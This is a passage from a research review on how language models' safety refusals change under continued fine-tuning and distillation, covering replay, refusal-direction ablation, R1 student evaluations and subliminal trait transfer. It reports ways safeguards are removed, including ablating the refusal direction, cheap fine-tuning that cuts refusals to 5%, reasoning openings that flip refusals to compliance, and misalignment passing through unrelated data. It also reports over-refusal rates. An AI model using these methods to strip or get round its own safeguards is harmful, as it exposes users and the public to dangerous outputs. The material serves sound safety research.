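Researchers who study how networks forget old tasks have long used a simple remedy, *experience replay*: keep some of the old data and mix it into later training. Here the "old task" is safe conduct. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept 500 examples, of which 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. They added all 500 to the training data for each task and minimized

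$$L=\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X),Y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X_r),Y_r\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(X_r),Z_r\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ gives the model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into next-token probabilities. $X$ and $Y$ are the task's prompts and answers, and $X_r$ and $Y_r$ are the stored ones. CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary SFT loss. $Z_r$ holds the original model's logits for the stored answers, computed before any of the three tasks. MSE is the mean squared difference between $Z_r$ and the current model's logits.

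With $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the model learns to imitate the supplied responses. With $\beta=0$ and $\alpha=1$, it learns to reproduce the original model's logits, a method called dark experience replay, or *logit replay* for short. This distills the first model in the chain into the latest one. It also removes one danger of a continued chain, because training compares every generation with the original, not just with its predecessor.

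The results below are averages over three of the six orders. Like XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal, but its harmless requests are generally harder to tell from harmful ones.

| Model and training | ASR | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Tasks and supplied responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
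| Tasks and original logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Tasks and both signals | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Tasks and supplied responses | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Tasks and original logits | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Tasks and both signals | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Training on the tasks alone made both models readier to answer everything. Llama went from refusing most of the difficult harmless requests to answering nearly all of them, so a change in willingness accounts for at least part of its higher ASR. (The later section on long chains separates willingness to answer from the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.)

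The supplied responses almost eliminated harmful answers, but they also raised Mistral's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard from about one in eight requests to two in three, even though 30% of the stored examples showed the model answering suspicious-looking requests helpfully. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried raising that share to half on Mistral, in two orders with both signals on. Over-refusal fell by 11 and 15 points, while ASR rose by 6 points in one order and 1 in the other.

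Logit replay left both models close to where they had started, including their faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. The stored examples contained none of these errors, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had kept only harmful requests that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Matching the original model's logits on those examples still carried over its general tendencies.

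The two signals partly counteract each other. On Mistral, adding the supplied responses to task training cut ASR by 68.6 points, but adding them to logit replay cut it by only 39.6 points. With both, the final ASR was still below the original model's in all six orders on both models.

None of this was visible in the models' performance on ordinary tasks. Mistral's average score on the code task stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 across all forms of training.

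The safety of the original model also explains why logit replay looked much better in an earlier experiment. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained pretrained models on 10,000 examples of safe behavior, then fine-tuned them on one further task. After training on grade-school mathematics, Llama-2-7B's ASR was 66.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5% with logit replay, and Mistral-7B's was 83.7% and 7.1%. The logits came from a model that had just been through safety training, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took theirs from a Mistral model that complied with half of the harmful requests.

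Alssum and colleagues also tested logit replay when a tenth of the training data was deliberately harmful. Logit replay kept Llama-2's ASR between 1.7% and 5.9% on three tasks, compared with 76.7% to 86.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Storing 50 safety examples worked nearly as well as storing 250. But the models trained with logit replay refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

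### The refusal direction

If fine-tuning damages refusals, the damage ought to be visible inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes how to find the part of them that governs refusal. One averages the activations over a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, and subtracts:

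$$\mathbf r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}\mathbf x(t)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}\mathbf x(t)$$

Here $\mathbf x(t)$ is the activation for prompt $t$ at a chosen layer and position, and $\mathbf r$ is the *refusal direction*. To remove it, the experimenters replaced every activation $\mathbf x$ with $\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf r}\hat{\mathbf r}^{\top}\mathbf x$, where $\hat{\mathbf r}$ is $\mathbf r$ scaled to length 1. Thirteen chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, then largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and adding $\mathbf r$ to the activations made them refuse harmless ones.

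Perhaps fine-tuning weakens refusals by rotating this direction, and a developer could protect them by keeping it fixed. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) proposes a training penalty that does this. *RefusalGuard* extends the idea to several refusal directions. In its tests on Llama-3.1-8B, ten harmful training examples were enough to shift those directions, and ASR rose as they shifted. ASR on one set of harmful requests was 70.5% after ordinary LoRA training and 0.9% with a method that penalizes changes along the original directions.

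Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the connection no longer holds when replay is used. They measured the cosine similarity between each final model's refusal direction and the original one, where 1 means the direction hasn't changed.

| Training | Mistral: cosine | Mistral: ASR | Llama: cosine | Llama: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Tasks and supplied responses | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
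| Tasks and original logits | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Tasks and both signals | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

Task training alone produced the least safe Mistral in the table and training with supplied responses produced the safest, although both turned the model's direction by almost the same amount. Logit replay barely moved the direction, but the attack success rate (ASR) was still 46.7%.

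These findings are compatible with *RefusalGuard*, whose models refused reliably at the start and were then trained on harmful examples, so any movement was likely to be for the worse. Mistral's original direction, by contrast, came from a model that answered half of the harmful requests, so preserving the direction also preserved that behaviour.

In Llama, removing the refusal direction eliminated 69% of the original model's refusals and 71% of those after logit replay, but only 6% after training on supplied responses. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recomputed the direction for each model, so a shift in the direction doesn't explain the drop. The retrained Llama refused harmful requests by some other means, perhaps using a different direction or a different layer. They examined only one layer and 60 prompts. Several directions are plausible, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language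 Models* (2026) reports distinct ones for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and refusing for lack of ability. Someone who tracked only the original direction through successive rounds of training could therefore conclude that a model's safety had been damaged when it had improved.

### Restricting what each step can change

Replay adds a counterweight to the task data. Other methods restrict the training itself. Guo, Wu and Yiu use 500 safety examples to estimate which directions in the LoRA weights matter most for safe answers, usually about eight per layer, and remove those directions from each update:

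$$\tilde g=(I-VV^{\top})\,g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the task loss, which the optimizer uses to update the weights, and the columns of $V$ are the protected directions. The full method relaxes this restriction in layers that matter less for safety and recomputes $V$ after each task. It also replays safety examples if the refusal rate falls more than 5% below its starting value.

After three tasks, Llama-2's safety score was 85.2 with this method and 43.6 without it. Mixing 10% safety examples into each task's data instead gave a score of 64.8. After five tasks, the scores with and without the method were 81.6 and 24.9. In the three-task test, performance on the tasks was only slightly lower with the method.

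The protected model still lost about two points with each task. One reason may be that Guo, Wu and Yiu also penalize divergence on safety prompts, but measure it from the previous model rather than the original, so small departures can add up.

They did not measure over-refusal, which can also increase under such restrictions, as it did with replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied a related technique, SafeLoRA, to models they had already trained on the tasks. It alters weight changes that don't fit the difference between the pretrained model and its chat version. Llama's ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but its over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral's ASR didn't fall at the same setting, although a stricter setting reduced it to 50.4% in one order.

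Bach and colleagues keep the training method the same but select which examples to train on. They suspected that the examples that produce the largest gradients undo the most safety training. For each batch, their method discards examples with unusually high or low loss, measures the gradient size of each remaining example, and trains on the 20% of the batch closest to the median gradient size. It needs no safety data, but training takes 1.5 times as long.

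This lowered average ASR over the four-task chain from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 18.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. Selecting examples at random lowered it to 31.1% and 31.9%, which on Llama is nearly half of the improvement. Shrinking large gradients instead of discarding the examples that produced them helped little, leaving Qwen's ASR at 31.2%. This suggests that the harm comes from the content of these examples, not just the size of the updates.

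The examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those near the median. Many were classification exercises or questions with brief answers, a poor match for a chat model that normally writes at length. The science-question task may contain many such examples, but its answer format can't fully explain the damage it did when it came last, because the same data raised Llama-3's ASR by under five points when it came first.

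## Refusals after distillation from a stronger model

In the chains described in the last two sections, each model started from its predecessor's weights and so inherited its refusals. A distilled student usually gets only the teacher's text, so its refusals must come from that text or from the student's earlier training.

A student that starts as a pretrained model has had no safety training, so if it answers harmful requests after distillation, it has failed to learn the teacher's refusals. A student that starts as a chat model can also lose refusals it already had. The student's final score isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Suppose a teacher answers 5% of harmful requests and its student answers 40% after distillation. Distillation made the student safer if it started as a pretrained model that answered 70%, but much less safe if it started as a chat model that answered 5%.

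### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller student models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and are built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek trained the students with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of these contained reasoning, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), and the other 200,000 covered writing, role-play and other general tasks.

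The 800,000 examples come from the third of four stages in the teacher's own training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the stages in order: SFT on a few thousand examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, a second round of SFT, and a second round of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the model from the second stage wrote candidate answers and DeepSeek kept the best.

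R1's dedicated harmlessness training came only in the fourth stage. DeepSeek trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used it to score R1's whole output, including the reasoning. The students learned from reasoning written before that stage. Their general examples came from the SFT data of DeepSeek's earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, so they may have included some refusals. The students had no reinforcement learning, and Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2025) found no documented safety training for them either.

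Published accounts differ on which weights the distilled students started from. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that the two students they studied started from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, report that all six started from chat versions, labelled "Instruct". DeepSeek's own list matches the report by Yamaguchi and colleagues. Five students started from pretrained models, and only the largest started from a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

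For those five, the student and the chat version started from the same weights. Meta or Alibaba trained the chat version to be an assistant, and DeepSeek trained the student to reason. Any gap in safety between them shows what the student failed to acquire, because the shared weights had no safety training to lose.

### One student, two evaluations

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 English-language tests on 121 models, including several R1 students. Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested all six students and their chat siblings on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark. It combines multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content with open questions that a model should refuse. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student appears in both evaluations. (Deniz and colleagues don't say which version of Llama-3.1-8B they compared it with, but its high safety scores suggest the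 chat version.)

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | R1 student |
|---|---|---|
| English: safety alignment score | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| English: resistance to jailbreaks | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| English: harmless requests handled properly | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| English: adversarial robustness | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Chinese: risky content recognized | 69.2% | 76.5% |
| Chinese: risky questions refused | 60.7% | 59.4% |
| Chinese: harmful answers | 3.7% | 3.0% |

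In English the student was clearly less safe than its sibling, although it handled harmless requests about equally well. In Chinese it recognized risks better and gave slightly fewer harmful answers.

Averaged over all six pairs, the students did slightly worse than the chat models on three of the Chinese measures. Their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 74.0%, compared with 76.2% for the chat models. Their refusal rate was 59.4%, compared with 60.7%, and the share of their answers that gave responsible guidance was 50.7%, compared with 55.6%. However, they gave fewer harmful answers, at 3.1% compared with 5.6%.

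Individual models differed widely from these averages. The 14B and 32B Qwen chat models gave no harmful answers, while their student siblings gave them 1.3% and 0.9% of the time. The smallest chat model, a mathematics specialist, did worse than its student sibling, with harmful answers 15.8% of the time compared with 7.1%. All six students were worse than their chat siblings at recognizing discrimination. The gap was widest at 7B, where the chat model scored 61.5% and the student 36.1%.

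These figures compare the same model before and after distillation only for the 70B student. Its accuracy at recognizing risky content fell from 87.4% to 82.6%, but it refused more of the risky questions (55.1%, up from 52.5%), and its rate of harmful answers roughly halved, from 6.9% to 3.5%. Distillation on DeepSeek's data therefore did not reduce this model's existing refusals, at least in Chinese.

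Language probably explains much of the disagreement between the two evaluations. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that Llama had been trained on little Chinese before DeepSeek's examples added more. The Llama chat model was therefore a low baseline for comparison in Chinese and a very high one in English, where Meta had concentrated its safety training. The English figures may also exaggerate the gap, because Deniz and colleagues cut off every answer at 2,048 tokens, which can stop a reasoning model before it refuses.

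### What the near-zero score measures

The most dramatic figure in the table, the 2.6 for adversarial robustness, is the share of sentences the model classified correctly, for example as positive or negative, after someone had altered the wording to mislead it. It comes from two tests, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, which don't measure refusals.

Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to off-policy distillation. They argue that training on the teacher's text pushes the probability of each exact sequence towards 1, so the student's distribution loses entropy and small changes in the input flip the output. They think on-policy training would have corrected this, but the teacher and students use different tokenizers, so their probabilities can't be compared directly.

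Their argument overlooks what the loss rewards. Averaged over everything the teacher might write in reply to a prompt $x$, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\big[-\log p_S(y\mid x)\big]=H(p_T)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's distributions over whole responses $y$, and $H(p_T)$ is the entropy of the teacher's. Since the student can't change $H(p_T)$, the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, spread included. The student's entropy would collapse only if it memorized individual examples, or if the selected examples were themselves very uniform.

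Deniz and colleagues also compared the models' last-layer activations at the end of 50 altered prompts. The cosine similarity between student and original averaged 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen. It was 0.83 and 0.53 for the Cogito models, which another developer made from the same two originals with a version of iterated distillation and amplification. The lower similarity shows that R1 distillation changed the models more, but not that it made them brittle. At the end of a prompt, a chat model is about to answer and an R1 student is about to start reasoning, so their activations should differ.

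Brittleness is unlikely to explain a score this low, because most of the tasks have two possible answers and guessing would score around 50%. The student also scored only 10.0, against the original's 79.4, on sentiment questions in unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English or text with typing errors. The scorer probably could not use many of the student's answers, because the reasoning ran past the token limit or the answers did not follow the required format. Another R1-distilled model, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6 for adversarial robustness under the same conditions, so distillation from R1 does not by itself cause the collapse.

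### Refusals that depend on the first sentence of reasoning

Models distilled from R1 refuse some harmful requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point in the reasoning where the choice to refuse or comply becomes fixed. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, had each model write five lines of reasoning per prompt, and sampled five final answers from each line. Answers from the same line of reasoning varied much less than answers across all five, so the reasoning affects whether the model refuses.

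They then chose 32 prompts for which the reasoning mattered most. They cut each line of reasoning after every sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut. In the 8B Llama student, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. One prompt asked for help with identity theft and stolen credit cards. When the reasoning began with the observation that "someone is asking me how" to do this, all 15 continuations refused. When it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do it, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1.

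The same two openings had nearly the same effect on the 7B Qwen student, with scores of 0.13 and 1.00. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students learned this pattern from their shared teacher. It could also come from pretraining, since the second opening reads like the start of a plan in any text. Testing the two pretrained models would help to decide between these explanations.

The pattern resembles shallow safety alignment, but the vulnerable point is the first sentence of the reasoning rather than the first words of the reply. It also suggests how harmless distillation data could make refusals rarer. Most of DeepSeek's reasoning examples presumably open by starting to solve a problem, and a student that opens its reasoning about a harmful request in the same way is likely to comply. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, the reasoning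 moved more gradually toward refusal or compliance.

### Training students on a teacher's refusals

If R1's students refuse too little because their data contained too few refusals, a student trained only on a safe teacher's answers to harmful requests should do better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They used its responses to about 28,000 risky prompts in ten languages to train three chat models with LoRA. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts in ten languages, some of them not in the training data. GPT-4o judged the answers.

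The teacher answered only 3.1% of the test prompts unsafely. All three students nevertheless ended up above their own starting rates:

| Student | Unsafe answers before | After all teacher responses | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Runs with other random seeds confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen. Llama's increase was within the noise, but its safe answers became rarer as incoherent or irrelevant ones replaced them. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse by 0.9 to 8.4 points. Gemma reached 19.8% when Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained all its weights instead of using LoRA, so LoRA was not the cause.

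These students began as chat models, so they lost safety they already had, even though their teacher, o1-mini, almost always behaved safely. But a language model classed only 57.2% of the teacher's responses as simple refusals. It classed another 33.1% as "boundary" cases, which included discussions of controversial history, answers to multiple-choice questions about safe conduct, and role-play that the teacher steered away from harm. A student that copies such answers practices engaging with dangerous topics without the hidden reasoning that kept o1-mini's answers safe.

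Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally and more than halved the damage to Gemma. This is good evidence that the content of the data matters, but the reduced dataset was also much smaller, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues didn't test an equally small sample of the full data. They also give no over-refusal rates, so the safer models may simply refuse more of everything that sounds risky. The models didn't refuse all requests, since Llama still solved 61.5% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems and Qwen 87.7%. Those scores were 9 and 4 points below the original models' and about the same as after training on the full data.

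Gemma still lost some safety, so even training on plain refusals can leave a model less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer two further explanations: the student forgets some of its earlier training, and it magnifies the teacher's small flaws. The mathematics scores support the idea of forgetting, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the teacher's flaws.

They also cite concurrent work in which training on a teacher's probabilities harmed safety more than training on its text. This doesn't necessarily contradict the success of logit replay in the previous section, because logit replay copies the student's own original model on safety prompts, while ordinary distillation trains the student to match a different model.

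### Safe answers with unsafe reasoning

A reasoning model can also learn the wrong thing from a safe answer. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained models distilled from R1 on refusals that the original distillation may have lacked. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, had R1 answer, and used a safety classifier to discard unsafe responses. They then fine-tuned each distilled model on 1,000 of the remaining responses and 100 answers to harmless requests.

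On 50 harmful test questions, the 7B Qwen student's attack success rate fell from 60% to 20%, so the teacher's refusals passed to the student when the questions were plain. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a refused request, the rate fell only from 66% to 54%, a difference of six questions.

The problem was the reasoning that came with R1's refusals. R1 often rejected the central request, such as instructions for a bomb, but still debated whether to play the character that the jailbreak had assigned to it. Zhang, Loye and colleagues call this "weak vacillation". The safety classifier did not catch this pattern, which grew from 33% to 66% of the data as the classifier removed worse examples. In a smaller test with 250 examples, removing all the other risky patterns did not lower the attack success rate, but removing weak vacillation as well lowered it from 45% to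 21%.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues made students more resistant to PAIR by changing the teacher's instructions. They told R1 to refuse at once and not look for alternative ways to comply, then trained the students on its answers. Averaged over four models, the attack success rate was 13%, compared with 63% for students trained on R1's default answers. Mathematics and coding scores mostly did not drop, but the 7B student's over-refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 6.7%.

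Training on refusals without reasoning left the 7B student's average attack success rate unchanged at 63.3% but cut Qwen3-14B's from 60.0% to 1.3%. So the "simple refusals" that helped the o1-mini students would not necessarily work on a model that reasons before it answers.

### A teacher's censorship and an unrelated task

DeepSeek's models also have refusals that other developers don't want their models to inherit. *R1dacted* (2025) describes R1's systematic refusal to answer politically sensitive questions. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* (July 2026), by Cyril Gorlla, founder of the AI company CTGT, examines whether a student model picks up such behaviour when it learns something else from the teacher. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, including the 120-billion-parameter version, on financial reasoning.

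CTGT then asked 152 pairs of questions, each about a Chinese subject and a comparable foreign one, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the main political pairs, the teacher's scores for the two kinds of question differed by 45 points. Every student's difference was within one point of its original model's.

The censorship was unlikely to pass from teacher to student, because the training data was very small and contained nothing about China. CTGT's write-up, as quoted in the discussion under Gorlla's post, mentions 176 on-policy examples and 181 SFT completions. Traits can pass through unrelated data, but mainly when teacher and student share their starting weights, and these models did not. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, CTGT did not test requests that trigger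 ordinary safety refusals.

GPT-OSS never had DeepSeek's censorship, and training it on a few hundred finance examples did not add any, so CTGT had none to remove. The result therefore doesn't support the Semafor reporter's inference that if censorship is so easy to strip away, other guardrails must be too.

### Anthropic's claim about illicit distillation

The same distinction matters for a widely noticed claim from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It wrote that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons, and that dangerous capabilities could spread "with many protections stripped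 out entirely".

Anthropic reports no test of a distilled model to support its claim. It competes with the three companies, and it used the announcement to argue for export controls. The claim is based on the accounts' requests, which were mostly for coding, tool use and reasoning. Answers to such requests contain few refusals, and the R1 students show that a model trained on such data can end up much less safe in English than a chat model made from the same weights.

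A student model's safety depends on its starting weights, on any refusals in the distillation data, and on the training its developer adds afterwards, such as the harmlessness stage that DeepSeek gave R1. The student can't "retain" its teacher's safeguards, because it never had them. Distillation also can't pass on protections that are outside the teacher model. DeepSeek's report, for example, rates R1's safety as moderate by itself and much better with an external risk control system.

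Developers can also distil refusals deliberately. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those topics.

The closest thing to a direct test is an April 2026 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* quotes. Kimi refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons than GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. That fits Anthropic's prediction, though it could equally reflect Moonshot's own choices in safety training. In the same evaluation, an expert fine-tuned Kimi in about ten hours, using less than $500 of computing, and cut its refusals on standard harm benchmarks from 100% to 5%.

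## Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can even acquire traits that appear nowhere in its training text, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. Their experiment has five steps:

1. Take a model and give one copy a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt such as "You love owls". This copy is the teacher.
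2. Ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as the continuation of a list of numbers.
3. Discard any output that has the wrong format or refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on what remains, without the system prompt.
5. Ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and compare it with a control student trained on numbers from an unmodified copy.

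Student models trained only on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. Students also became misaligned when trained on numbers, code or step-by-step reasoning from a misaligned teacher. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer when teacher and student had different starting weights. According to the news site The Decoder, AI classifiers did not reliably detect the traits in the data.

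The change can be very large. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and added politicians to the preferences tested. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of their answers, compared with 0.06% for control students.

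In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), student models trained on a misaligned teacher's number sequences gave misaligned answers 29.55% of the time. Penalizing movement in the direction of the trait during training cut this to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. However, a developer has to know which trait to look for before setting up the penalty.

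### The theorem about shared weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why shared weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher then takes a small step away from them. If the student takes a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, that step cannot move it away from the teacher, whatever prompts it trains on.

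The reason is easiest to see when imitation means reducing the squared difference between outputs. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared weights, $\Delta_T$ the teacher's small change to them, and $J(x)$ the matrix of how strongly each output for prompt $x$ responds to each weight at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs have then changed by about $J(x)\Delta_T$. One imitation step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

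$$\Delta_S\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big\|J(x)\Delta_T\big\|^2\ \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the two changes never point in opposing directions. If the teacher's change was a gradient step on some loss, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever the prompts $x$ are about.

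A student can move toward its teacher overall while moving away from it on a particular trait. Suppose both start with the same two weights, and their answer to a number prompt is the first weight minus the second. If the teacher's weights change by $(1, 2)$, its answer drops by 1, and the student matches that answer by moving $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The dot product of the two changes is $-0.5+1=0.5$, which is positive, so the student has moved in the teacher's direction overall. But its first weight has moved in the opposite direction, so any behaviour that depends only on that weight is now further from the teacher's.

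The product can also be zero or too small to matter. The theorem does not cover a student and teacher with different starting weights, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that it is a local result about the student's first step. If the teacher has moved far from its starting weights, or the student trains for many steps, the student's later steps may not stay aligned with the teacher's change.

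*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether gradient alignment lasts, using a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The teacher learned to recognize digits with ten of its outputs and had three spare outputs with no meaning. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match only the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of real digits, compared with 10% expected by chance.

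The gradients for imitation and for digit recognition were almost at right angles throughout training, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each update, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%, though the student imitated the spare outputs as well as before. A very small overlap between gradients can therefore transfer a skill if it persists over many steps.

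### An artifact of LoRA, or a steering vector?

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how the effect arises in language models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of the LoRA adapters when training Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

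Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt. One set of student models talked about wolves in 50.4% of answers under the prompt they had trained with, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Switching on the LoRA additions only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably.

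In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) investigated what the student learns. A *steering vector* is a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. For example, adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse. The researchers computed a steering vector for the trait by averaging the difference between the teacher's activations with and without the trait prompt. When they removed this vector from the teacher as it wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. Students trained on unaltered numbers developed a similar vector, and undoing the shift along it removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

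This account predicts which traits will pass to a student. When Blank and colleagues added the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs directly to the model, it didn't favour those animals, and students didn't learn those preferences either. Different models rarely transmit traits to each other, and the account suggests this is because each model represents a concept along its own direction. Steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences.

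The two accounts are compatible. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, and a low-rank addition may make a single steering vector the easiest thing to learn.

Later experiments weaken the claim that LoRA is necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) transferred animal preferences with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, although it used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model with no chat training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) tested whether number sequences can change the images a model generates. Fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher produced more cats than the original model, and the increase among LoRA students was nearly as large at rank 256 as at rank 8. Even if LoRA were necessary, the effect would matter in practice because many developers fine-tune with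 it.

### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested whether shared weights are necessary. They compared models pretrained from the same or different random weights, with their data in the same or a different order. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) |
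|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every row, far more often than chance would explain, but outside the first row it was much less common and usually small. Shared weights therefore make a large difference but aren't necessary. The theorem strictly applies only to the first row, because even models that begin pretraining from the same random weights have diverged by the time fine-tuning starts.

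It is also unclear what in the numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) models the teacher as a nearly random network and finds that only an identical network can trace its outputs back to the trait. That would explain why Cloud and colleagues lost the signal when they shuffled the numbers. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, drawn in proportion to how often the teacher used it, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia, though only 5% to 36% did in OLMo.

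Traits pass between different models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, one led by Draganov and one by Aden-Ali, in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text. Such text can express an attitude toward something without naming it, so some of this transfer may be ordinary learning from meaning that the filter missed.

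### Failed transfers and related traits

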